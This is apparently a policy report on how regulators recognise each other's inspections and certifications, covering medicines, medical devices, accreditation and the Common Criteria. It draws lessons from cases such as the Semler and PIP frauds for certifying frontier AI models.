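| Medicines still in clinical trials | Not yet covered |
| Cell, gene and other advanced therapies | Not covered |
| Human blood, plasma, tissues and organs | Excluded |

The agreement also leaves out medical devices, many of which private companies certify in Europe. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* points out that the FDA and the EU do not accept each other's inspections for those therapies. Regulators have found it easiest to trust each other on established products and hardest on new ones, which frontier AI models more closely resemble.

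### How many inspections it saved

In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, the FDA's Mark Abdoo (2019) reported that the agency deferred 157 inspections in the EU during the agreement's first two years, after reading European inspectors' findings. European authorities carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 at theirs. Deferred inspections may still take place later, so these deferrals eliminated at most 157 visits. Abdoo did not report how many European inspections of American factories the agreement had made unnecessary.

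Later figures are hard to reconcile. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA counted 44 inspections under its recognition agreements in the 2022 financial year, 190 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. For 2025, the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 392 routine inspections by recognised partners, 368 of them in the EU. But its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts only 61 partner inspections in addition to the agency's own for the same year. The first report covers a wider range of products, including animal medicines, but neither report explains the gap. The second also records 69 partner inspections that the FDA used when considering applications for new or changed medicines, more than in any earlier year.

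The agreement has saved hundreds of inspections or made them less urgent, but it has not ended duplicate inspections. ECA Academy's *More FDA Inspections again* reports an industry survey of 26 large drug companies, which found that FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023 and that the agreement could have covered about three quarters of them. The FDA may have had good reasons for some of these visits. Nobody has measured whether patients are safer because inspectors spent the saved time elsewhere.

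### Prequalification and the buyers behind it

The EU and the United States could have inspected each other's factories, though it would have been expensive. Many poorer countries cannot carry out such inspections at all. A health ministry buying malaria tablets from an Indian manufacturer may have nobody who can judge the clinical data or inspect the factory.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has prequalified medicines since 2001, beginning with treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer submits its data on a product, and WHO assessors, many on loan from national regulators, review it. Inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the laboratory that ran the studies. WHO adds products that pass to a public list and can remove them if the company fails a later check.

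Each country still decides whether to license a medicine on the list, though WHO can speed up that decision by sharing its assessment and inspection reports in confidence. *Harmonization of medical products regulation*, a study of East Africa, found that regulators in Rwanda, Uganda and Zanzibar used inspection reports from WHO prequalification and from trusted foreign authorities. *Expanding global access to essential medicines* (2018) stresses that local inspectors need uncensored reports and the skills to interpret them.

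Buyers give prequalification much of its force. The Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poorer countries, generally requires its grants to be spent on medicines that WHO has prequalified or a trusted regulator has authorised. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys prequalified vaccines for many governments. Manufacturers have no legal duty to apply to WHO, but those that don't may lose their largest customers. This gives WHO influence over factories that it has no power to inspect, fine or close.

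This influence extends only to medicines these buyers pay for. A private pharmacy can stock a medicine that WHO has never examined if national law allows it, and a government spending its own budget can choose a cheaper supplier. Manufacturers would also have less reason to apply if aid were cut. For some niche products, orders may never have been large enough to cover the cost of an application.

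WHO also assesses regulators. Buyers of medicines for aid programmes used to rely on a group of "stringent" authorities, defined largely by their links to ICH. Most were in rich countries, and these links were a weak test of competence. In 2022 WHO began replacing the label with a list of WHO-Listed Authorities, which have to pass an assessment of their legal powers, procedures and performance. South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland were the first three listed, in October 2023. The assessments resemble ICAO's audits of aviation authorities, except that WHO publishes a list of regulators whose work others can rely on. Being listed can give a country influence abroad, because buyers and smaller regulators may then use its approvals.

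### How the Semler findings spread

In 2016 regulators had to undo approvals based on the work of one laboratory, Semler Research, a contract company in Bangalore, India. Semler ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic medicine delivers the same amount of drug into the blood, at the same rate, as the original. Makers of generics usually rely on such a study instead of repeating the original clinical trials, so one laboratory can supply crucial evidence for many manufacturers.

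FDA inspectors visited Semler's laboratory between 29 September and 9 October 2015 and found that samples from study participants had been substituted and manipulated. Swapping blood samples can make two products look equivalent when they are not.

WHO was the first to act publicly. In a notice of concern on 12 April 2016, it questioned 11 studies behind prequalified medicines and another 12 medicines under assessment, according to RAPS (2016). Eight days later, FDA told companies in its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016) that Semler's studies were unacceptable and they would have to repeat them. In July, EMA recommended suspending medicines that national authorities in the EU had approved based on Semler's work. It also advised against authorising any new medicine that relied only on Semler's work until the applicant had other data. The trade publication Citeline's *Semler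 Dirty Data* reported more than 200 suspended products in its headline and close to 300 in its text.

Semler's chief executive, Krathish Bopanna, denied any wrongdoing and complained that EMA had never inspected his company and that WHO was only extrapolating from the FDA's findings. He had a point about the number of independent checks. EMA's review followed the FDA's inspection, so the three bodies had not carried out three separate investigations. The approvals of the Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness. Here, though, the shared finding was a reason for caution, and a company could answer it with a new study from another laboratory.

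The three responses also differed. The FDA asked for new studies, WHO issued a warning about products on its list, and EMA recommended suspensions. All three could act because approval files recorded which laboratory had done each study. Without those records, EMA would have known that some generics had been approved on bad data, but not which ones.

More than six months passed between the FDA's inspection and its public notice, and EMA's recommendation took another three months. The delay is easier to understand because the finding proved only that the evidence for the medicines was unreliable, not that any particular one was harmful or ineffective. But patients were taking some of these medicines in the meantime.

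### Accepting evidence and accepting a decision

WHO defines reliance as giving another regulator's work significant weight in one's own decision. *Reliance into Action* emphasises that the relying authority remains independent and accountable. Accepting another country's decision goes further. Mexico unilaterally recognised medicine approvals by trusted foreign authorities, which helped to relieve shortages, according to the National Academies. EU members recognise one another's marketing approvals as well as their inspections, as the trade magazine PharmTech notes, but they also share medicines law and courts.

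A country could accept another country's tests of an AI model and still make its own decision about the model. Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute tests an American model's hacking ability, and Brazil must decide whether its banks may use the model. If Brazil accepts the evidence, it agrees that the tested version, with its safeguards, broke into a certain number of simulated networks. Brazilian officials can then ask whether local banks have defences like those of the simulated networks and whether the safeguards work in Portuguese. They might ban a model that Britain allows, or allow it only for certain tasks.

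If Brazil accepts Britain's decision, it allows whatever Britain allows. This is quicker and requires hardly any specialists. But Brazil also accepts Britain's tolerance for risk and the effects of any commercial or diplomatic pressure on the British government. It would have little basis for objecting later, because it would not have examined the reasons for the approval.

Accepting evidence therefore seems the better starting point for AI, but Brazil would need the full report, including attack methods that the developer and the British government may want to keep secret, and staff who could understand it. It would also need grounds for trusting the British testers, and joint tests by national AI institutes have not yet produced anything like the audits that the FDA watched in Europe. Some countries will lack the staff for this and will have to accept someone else's verdict, as many already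 do with medicines.

If an international certificate came with a detailed report, countries without specialists could use the certificate, and countries with specialists could examine the report and disagree. The report would have to name the model version, the tests and the laboratory, so that governments could find every approval that depended on a laboratory whose work proved unreliable. Semler's customers could send the same tablets to another laboratory, but repeating an AI evaluation might be harder because the developer may already have replaced the version that the first laboratory tested.

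Purchasing power would be harder to copy. The Global Fund can influence manufacturers because it buys large quantities of a few medicines. Development banks and governments could likewise refuse to pay for uncertified AI systems, which would give developers that want their business a reason to apply for certification. But they would have no such influence over a developer that earns its money elsewhere, or over a model that a company uses only internally.

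## Private certifiers of medical devices

Medicine regulators mostly use their own inspectors, but for medical devices the European Union leaves much of the checking to certifiers called notified bodies, most of them private companies. A national authority approves each certifier and notifies the European Commission, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses a notified body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. Only makers of the lowest-risk devices, such as simple bandages, can declare themselves that their devices meet the rules.

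For riskier devices, the certifier audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which is its procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products. For the riskiest, such as heart valves, the certifier also examines the design. With a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every EU country without approval from any health ministry. The EU's AI Act also uses these certifiers, called notified bodies, for some high-risk AI systems.

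### Why the weakest certifier sets the level

If a strict certifier in the Netherlands refuses to approve a new hip implant, the manufacturer can try a more lenient one in another EU country, whose certificate is equally valid. Dutch surgeons are then allowed to use the implant, and the strict certifier has lost a customer without protecting anyone. The national authorities have little reason to intervene, because each supervises only the certifiers in its own country. Those certifiers may earn fees from manufacturers worldwide, while most of the patients at risk live elsewhere.

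In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested certifiers with an invented hip implant that had the same flaws as a type already withdrawn from sale. They offered the paperwork to several certifiers, and one in Slovakia was prepared to approve the design. A manufacturer with a bad product needs only one such certifier to reach the whole market. The test doesn't show that lax certifiers were common, and many manufacturers would avoid one because hospitals care about reputation.

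An international AI certificate would have the same weakness if developers could choose their assessor and every government had to accept the result.

### How PIP deceived its certifier

The best-known failure of the European system involved TÜV Rheinland, a large and well-known certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired it to audit PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test finished implants.

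The approved design called for a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with much cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) says that PIP showed the auditors extensive records for the approved gel and systematically concealed everything about the other one. TÜV Rheinland has an interest in this account, but the French criminal courts also treated the company as a victim of the fraud.

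After surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often, the French medicines and devices regulator inspected PIP's premises in March 2010 and found evidence of the industrial silicone. The regulator suspended sales, and TÜV Rheinland then suspended its certificates. By that time, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices* notes that the industrial gel was prone to rupture and could cause inflammation and irritation.

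An AI developer could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did. PIP had to hide drums of silicone and the invoices for them, whereas a developer could let the assessor test one version of a model and give customers another. An assessor who examined only the developer's procedures would probably not notice. To certify a model, an assessor would therefore need a way to confirm that customers are using the version it tested.

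### Was the certifier liable?

PIP's managers were convicted of fraud, but the company was bankrupt and could not compensate the women. Many of them sued TÜV Rheinland instead, as did six distributors of the implants.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received her implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices. According to the law firm CMS (2017), German courts rejected her claim before the country's highest civil court asked the EU's top court to interpret the law.

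The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law when patients could claim compensation.

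French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes how the first court ordered the company to make initial payments. An appeal court cleared it in 2015 and told the women to repay the money. France's highest court overturned that ruling three years later, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). The law firm Jones Day (2019) connects the highest court's decision to TÜV Rheinland's statement that it had audited PIP's records of raw materials.

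| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Frankenthal, Germany | Not liable |
| 2013 | Toulon, France | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the EU | No general duty to inspect unannounced, but a duty to act on evidence of problems |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | France's highest court | 2015 ruling overturned |
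| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable to some of the women, for failings from September 2006 |

The last two courts reached opposite conclusions on much the same facts, within about four months of each other. The Paris court found that some evidence could have led TÜV Rheinland to take further measures from September 2006. The Versailles court found that the company had responded appropriately to what it knew.

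The threat of being sued should make a certifier more careful. But these rulings came up to 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and a certifier deciding in 2006 whether to make an extra check could not have predicted them. A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem also gives the certifier little reason to look for problems. Wider liability would solve this, but it might drive certifiers out of the business, and Europe soon had too few of them.

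### Joint assessments and unannounced audits

The EU first changed how it supervises certifiers. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined national authorities in assessing their certifiers, so countries whose patients depend on a foreign certifier have some say in whether it is competent. This peer evaluation directly addresses the problem of the weakest certifier.

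The Commission also recommended in 2013 that certifiers visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every three years. On these visits they were to compare the amount of important raw materials a company had bought with the number of products it had made. At PIP, that comparison might have exposed the fraud. The old law already allowed unannounced inspections, as Jones Day points out, but it did not generally require certifiers to make them.

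The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 put many of these changes into binding law and became mandatory in May 2021. It requires certifiers to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years, less often than the Commission had recommended, and to test samples of the products. Manufacturers may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. They can still apply to a second certifier after the first has turned them down, but they must disclose any earlier refusal.

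### Fewer certifiers and longer waits

Every certifier had to reapply under the new Regulation, and many were slow to qualify or chose not to continue. Only 18 had approval by the end of 2020, a few months before the rules became mandatory, according to *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association. Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR* later reported 26, compared with 50 under the old rules. The number did not return to 50 until 2024.

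Manufacturers have less choice than even that number suggests. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) found that 33 of the association's 41 members had each issued fewer than 300 certificates under the new rules, and half had issued 68 or fewer. The other eight must have issued well over half of the total.

In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey for the European Commission, *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 62 per cent of certifiers that had issued certificates for a quality system alone typically needed 13 to 18 months to issue a new one. Certificates that also covered a product took longer, with 31 per cent of certifiers needing 19 to 24 months. These times start when the manufacturer and certifier sign a contract, often weeks or months after the manufacturer applies.

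By February 2026 certifiers had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as applications that were refused or withdrawn, so not all of the difference is a backlog. Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 certifiers said that more than half of the files they received were complete. In an earlier round of the survey, 48 of the 52 told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that manufacturers had asked to submit their technical files late.

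The certifiers could not replace all the old certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a study for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Some of the abandoned products may have been unsafe or obsolete, but others may have been useful and sold too few units to justify the cost of a new certificate.

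In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the proposal would replace fixed five-year certificates with continuing reviews, reduce routine audits to one every two years and routinely allow remote audits. The certifiers warn of a greater risk to public health (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*), though they have a financial interest because they earn their living from audits. Even so, it would be easier to hide industrial silicone from a remote auditor than from one in the factory.

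Frontier models change too quickly for waits this long, so an AI scheme would have to recruit and vet its assessors before requiring a certificate for market access.

### One audit for five regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States also rely on private auditors. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit of a manufacturer's quality system covers the requirements of every one of these countries where it sells, but the countries have not agreed to accept a single verdict. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, began developing the programme in 2012. Ramakrishna (2026), in *Medical Device TGA Update*, counts 17 recognised auditing organisations and more than 7,500 participating manufacturing sites in 83 countries.

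As in Europe, the manufacturer chooses and hires its auditor. The auditor checks the company against ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, and against each country's additional rules. It then uploads its report to a secure platform that the regulators share (Duffy, 2024, *Case studies in post market reliance implementation*).

Each regulator decides what to do with the results. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate before it will license most devices above the lowest risk class. Australia's regulator, the TGA, accepts the certificates as evidence and usually does not audit the same companies again, though it can. Brazil, Japan and the United States can use the reports instead of their own routine inspections in some circumstances, according to RAPS (2017). An MDSAP audit therefore does not give access to all five markets the way a European certificate gives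 access to all 27 EU countries.

The two systems use many of the same companies. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 17 of 53 European notified bodies said they or a sister company were also MDSAP auditors. They had issued 1,620 European device certificates after audits that covered both sets of rules. The EU is only an observer of MDSAP.

### How auditors grade their findings

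Auditors often classify problems as "major" or "minor". The five regulators found this too crude for exchanging information and use grades from 1 to 5, which FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) explains. A problem with an indirect effect on a device's safety or performance, such as poor document control, starts at 1. A problem with a direct effect, such as a fault in production, starts at 3. The auditor then adds one point for each of three aggravating factors:

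grade = starting grade + repeated problem + no written procedure and no proper practice + faulty devices released

The maximum score is 5, even if the points add up to 6. Suppose a manufacturer sterilises its devices with radiation but skips the quarterly checks that the sterilisation standard requires. That problem starts at 3. It rises to 4 if auditors found the same problem at a recent audit, and to 5 if devices that did not meet the requirements have also reached the market.

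The grade stays the same after the manufacturer fixes the problem, so regulators can see how serious it was. Regulators get a notice within five days for the most serious findings, and for fraud or a risk to the public. The audit as a whole has no grade. It produces a list of findings, whether one 5 or several 3s, and each regulator weighs the list under its own law.

AI assessors could grade their findings in the same way, but the rules for medical devices are based on long experience of which factory faults lead to unsafe products. No one knows as much about which faults in an AI developer's procedures lead to dangerous models, so the starting grades would be largely guesswork at first.

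### How regulators assess the auditors

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), government employees rather than a private accreditation body decide which auditors are competent. IMDRF's *MDSAP Assessment and Decision Process for the Recognition of an Auditing Organization* (2021) describes a cycle of three or four years that starts with a document review and a visit to the auditor's head office. Officials also watch the auditor at work during audits of manufacturers. They repeat their checks every year and decide at the end of the cycle whether to renew the auditor's recognition.

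Regulators grade each of an auditor's failings from 1 to 4, and raise the grade by one if they find the same failing twice in one cycle. They can limit the kinds of work an auditor may do or end its recognition, though the auditor can appeal.

This is closer supervision than TÜV Rheinland faced when it audited PIP. Regulators also see the auditors' reports, so they can notice if one auditor is unusually lenient. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the auditor, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this affects what auditors report. Auditors also behave better when officials accompany them, much as PIP did when TÜV Rheinland visited.

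### Canada makes the audit compulsory

Few manufacturers joined while the programme was voluntary everywhere. The regulators hoped to attract about 330 manufacturing sites during a pilot from 2014 to 2016, but only 161 had signed up by the end.

Canada announced in December 2015 that it would require the audit. Its rules already made manufacturers get a certificate from a private auditor, and from January 2019 it would accept only the MDSAP version. Mulero's *Canada Completes Transition to MDSAP* (2019) reports that the programme had 2,629 sites by September 2018, about 16 times as many as at the end of 2016. More than half were in the United States, where the audit was voluntary. BSI's *Canada ends transition period to the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* attributes the rapid growth to the Canadian requirement. The other four regulators gained a large supply of audit reports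 without having to require participation.

Small companies were the most likely to leave. In December 2017 Canada's regulator surveyed its licence holders, and 1,455 companies replied. Hamelin's *Status of Transition in Canada* reports that 74 per cent planned to switch to the new audit, 14 per cent did not and the rest were unsure. Of those that did not, 61 per cent said their Canadian sales were too low to justify the cost. Most were small or very small. Canada later cancelled most of the licences held by companies that declined to switch.

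Auditors struggled to keep up in Canada, as they did in Europe. Manufacturers complained of long waits for audits and certificates, and in April 2018 Canada agreed to accept evidence of an audit that year from companies still waiting for their certificate. The delay was modest compared with Europe's. Canada had given three years' notice, and the auditors in the pilot already certified manufacturers for the Canadian market.

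A medium-sized market was thus enough to establish an international audit programme. This suggests that a few governments could start one for AI without waiting for the United States or China. But a device manufacturer that left Canada gave up sales to avoid an audit whose cost was known. A frontier developer might find it easier to withhold a model from a medium-sized country than to open its systems to an outside assessor, and the country might lose more than the developer.

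### What the pilot found

The regulators evaluated their own pilot in FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017). Of 108 randomly chosen audit reports, 88 per cent followed the programme's rules, compared with a target of 70 per cent.

In a harder test, Australia, Brazil, Japan and the United States each reviewed the same 61 reports to see whether they could use them to make decisions. Canada did not take part, because it bases its decisions on certificates. Only 36 of the reports, or 59 per cent, were usable by all four regulators, against a target of more than 80 per cent. Three of the four could each use more than 80 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from differences between the regulators' needs. Many of the other reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The regulators also revised the report template.

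The regulators also dropped one of their original tests, which would have checked whether they reached the same conclusions from the same report at least 80 per cent of the time. They said this was because each of them judges reports against different criteria. That is an odd reason, since the test was supposed to cover only the requirements they had in common. Without it, it remained unclear whether two regulators reading the same evidence about the same rule would agree. Consistency between auditors was also still an issue in 2024, when Duffy listed it among the programme's main challenges and opportunities.

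The regulators' governing council concluded that the pilot had shown the programme to be viable, which seems fair for a shared audit. But the pilot measured reports, timetables and participation, not whether the audits made devices safer or would have caught a company like PIP. Even with an international standard and an existing group of auditors to build on, two-fifths of the reports were not usable as written by all five regulators. Governments that want to share AI assessments should expect to do worse at first, but they could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on what a report must contain before anyone writes one.

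## Accredited certifiers and the Common Criteria for computer security

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators themselves decide which auditors are competent. Most other industries leave that decision to accreditation bodies, and an AI company with a certificate for how it manages AI probably got it through the accreditation system. Computer security has a separate arrangement called the Common Criteria, in which government agencies certify software and hardware and other governments accept the result. It is the nearest precedent for certifying an AI model. Its hardest problem is that software changes faster than laboratories can examine it, which would also be a problem for AI.

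### Who checks the certifiers

ISO and the IEC write the standards, certifiers apply them, and accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers. The accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, so a buyer in Brazil has some reason to trust a certifier that only the Korean accreditation body has examined.

Two organisations used to run this peer evaluation. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt with laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly with certifiers. They set up their recognition arrangements in 2000 and voted to merge in 2019, according to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The merged organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, is a non-profit society registered in New Zealand and took over on 1 January 2026. Its launch announcement (Global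 Accreditation Cooperation, 2026) said that one recognition arrangement would cover everything the two old ones did. Six regional groups still support the peer evaluations, and existing accreditations remain valid during the changeover.

UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". For regulated products, acceptance depends on national law. The new organisation asks regulators to prepare to cite its arrangement in their laws, but a certificate gives access to a market only where a law or a buyer accepts it.

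The certificate is also only as informative as the standard behind it. If the standard requires only that a company keep records of its risk assessments, the certifier, the accreditation body and its foreign peers can all do their jobs well without anyone checking whether the product is dangerous.

### AI certificates that already exist

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. According to Biometric Update, the certificate covers organisational governance, not product performance. A company could hold it and still release a model that helps people write malware, if it had followed its own procedure for weighing that risk.

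A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. These include what auditors must know and how they calculate the time an audit needs. BSI, the British standards body, said that hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance, many of them AI developers, and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*. The new rules should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare, but they do not require anyone to test a model.

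Certifiers have also begun to assess AI products. In October 2026, BSI launched three schemes, including a test for language-model applications that can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. Another BSI scheme examines how a developer manages the risks of a single product, and leads to a certificate. Neither is designed to test whether a frontier model can break into networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

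BSI's remaining scheme prepares companies for the EU's AI Act. It covers biometric systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. Assessors review the technical documentation, the provider's quality system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. BSI cannot yet issue the official certificate because it is still seeking designation as a notified body under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited another certifier, DEKRA, for the same work in March 2026, but DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

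They have some time, because the EU has postponed the rules. In its preamble, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that the technical standards and the national systems for assessing products were both late. The standards will tell companies how to comply, and the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Modulos, which sells software for AI governance, set out the new dates:

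| High-risk AI systems | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant design change |
| Such older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

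Even then, outside assessors will review only some of these systems. Providers may assess most non-biometric stand-alone systems themselves, and AI inside a regulated product does not automatically need assessment by a notified body. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already work under product laws, such as the medical device law, may assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Once that period ends, about six months before the rules for such products apply, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act.

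If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, and the EU AI Act requires an outside assessment, the European Commission will generally have to arrange or carry it out before the system goes on sale. This could give a public authority experience of examining frontier developers' products. But the assessment would concern a system with a particular use, such as identifying faces. The Act puts other duties on the makers of general-purpose models and does not require the models to be certified.

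### How the Common Criteria works

A Common Criteria certificate is closer to what a frontier model would need, because it covers a specific version of a specific product. The Common Criteria is an international standard for describing and checking the security of computer products. Governments have a separate agreement to recognise each other's certificates. The agreement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. About half issue certificates, while the others, such as Austria, only accept them, according to Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA*.

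An evaluation depends on two documents. A protection profile sets out the minimum security requirements for a type of product, such as mobile phones. A security target states what one product claims to do. The manufacturer chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, which tests the product against both documents. The national scheme, usually a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. The government therefore has a larger role than in Europe's system for medical devices, where the private certifier makes that decision.

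In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the scheme, called the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). It uses nine commercial laboratories, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025).

If no protection profile fits, or if the scheme allows a choice, the manufacturer can pick one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs):

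| Level | Official name | Must other members accept an evaluation at this level? |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Yes |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Only under an agreed profile |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Only under an agreed profile |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | No |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | No |
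| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | No |

A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure the product is. At EAL1, they mostly check that the product's security functions work as described. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a mathematical treatment of the design. A firewall with a high level but few security claims may protect a network less well than one with a lower level and more claims.

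Evaluators examine the evidence one category at a time, in what the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls a "ping-pong" process. The laboratory raises a problem, the manufacturer changes the product or the document, and the laboratory checks again.

### From application to certificate

Apple released iOS 18, the iPhone's operating system, in September 2024. The evaluation could not finish before then because, according to Apple's *iOS security certifications*, only a final, publicly released version qualifies. Apple hired the laboratory atsec, and the application used the protection profile for mobile devices, with extra modules for functions such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and unlocking by face or fingerprint. Under the American scheme, NIAP formally accepts the product for evaluation at a kickoff meeting with the laboratory.

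NIAP's *Validation Report for Apple iOS 18* (2025) describes how the evaluators then installed the software as a customer would and tested it from April to July 2025, partly in atsec's laboratories in Austin and Munich and partly on Apple's premises in California and Prague. They also searched public lists of known vulnerabilities on 11 dates between June and November, and scanned the phones for network ports that should not have been open. Three reviewers from The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, checked the laboratory's work for NIAP. The validation report and the certificate are dated 15 December 2025.

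The certificate applies only to iOS 18.3.1, on a list of iPhone models. It does not cover iCloud storage, the Siri interface or two-factor authentication for Apple accounts. The evaluators looked only for "obvious" vulnerabilities, meaning those that an attacker could exploit with little knowledge, skill or equipment.

By then Apple had already released the next major version, iOS 26. The same thing had happened with the three versions before iOS 18:

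| Version | Released | Certified | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 15 | September 2021 | November 2022 | 14 months |
| iOS 16 | September 2022 | October 2023 | 13 months |
| iOS 17 | September 2023 | June 2025 | 21 months |
| iOS 18 | September 2024 | December 2025 | 15 months |

In June 2026 Apple still listed iOS 26 as under evaluation. Apple released macOS 26, its system for Mac computers, in September 2025, and the report on its evaluation is dated July 2026 (NIAP's *Validation Report for Apple macOS 26 Tahoe* (2026)).

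These delays include any time before Apple and the laboratory started work, so they overstate the length of the evaluation. Canada expects laboratories to finish within six months, counted from when they finish evaluating the security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025). In QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*, one European laboratory advertises evaluations slightly above EAL4 in four months, and it also sells preparatory work done before the official start.

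Published prices are scarce and old. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture notes from when the agreement had 26 members, puts an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. A frontier developer could easily afford these fees, but the time would matter more to it.

### Why governments agreed to recognise less

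Members originally recognised each other's evaluations up to EAL4. Under a revised agreement that took effect in September 2014, they have to recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a "collaborative" protection profile, which an international group of experts has written for that type of product. If a laboratory in Japan evaluates a product at EAL4 without such a profile, Germany has to recognise only the part of the work that belongs to EAL2. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity office (BSI), summarises the revised agreement.

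The change came from doubts that certificates were comparable. The equipment supplier Black Box explains that products with the same level could have been tested for different functions, which made them very difficult to compare. In 2013 the American scheme stopped accepting evaluations based on levels and turned to protection profiles, which it expected to give repeatable results. Higher levels also leave more to the evaluators' judgement of a design, which a foreign agency cannot easily check from a certificate.

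The Common Criteria Management Committee, which represents the member governments, said in its *Vision Statement* that it wanted to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without severely affecting their price or availability. It proposed that technical communities write profiles for each type of product, and that members recognise whatever common level those profiles could achieve. In practice, governments accepted less thorough tests so that testing would be more consistent.

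A smaller group of European countries kept recognising each other's certificates at higher levels. Under their agreement, SOG-IS, an EAL4 certificate from one member counted as EAL4 in the others, according to Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*. The EU now has its own scheme, the EUCC, which certified French identity-card software above EAL4 and EAL5 in 2026, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of almost 7,000 certificates. Recognition at these levels has worked among neighbours with similar laws and for products, such as smart cards, that change relatively little after manufacture.

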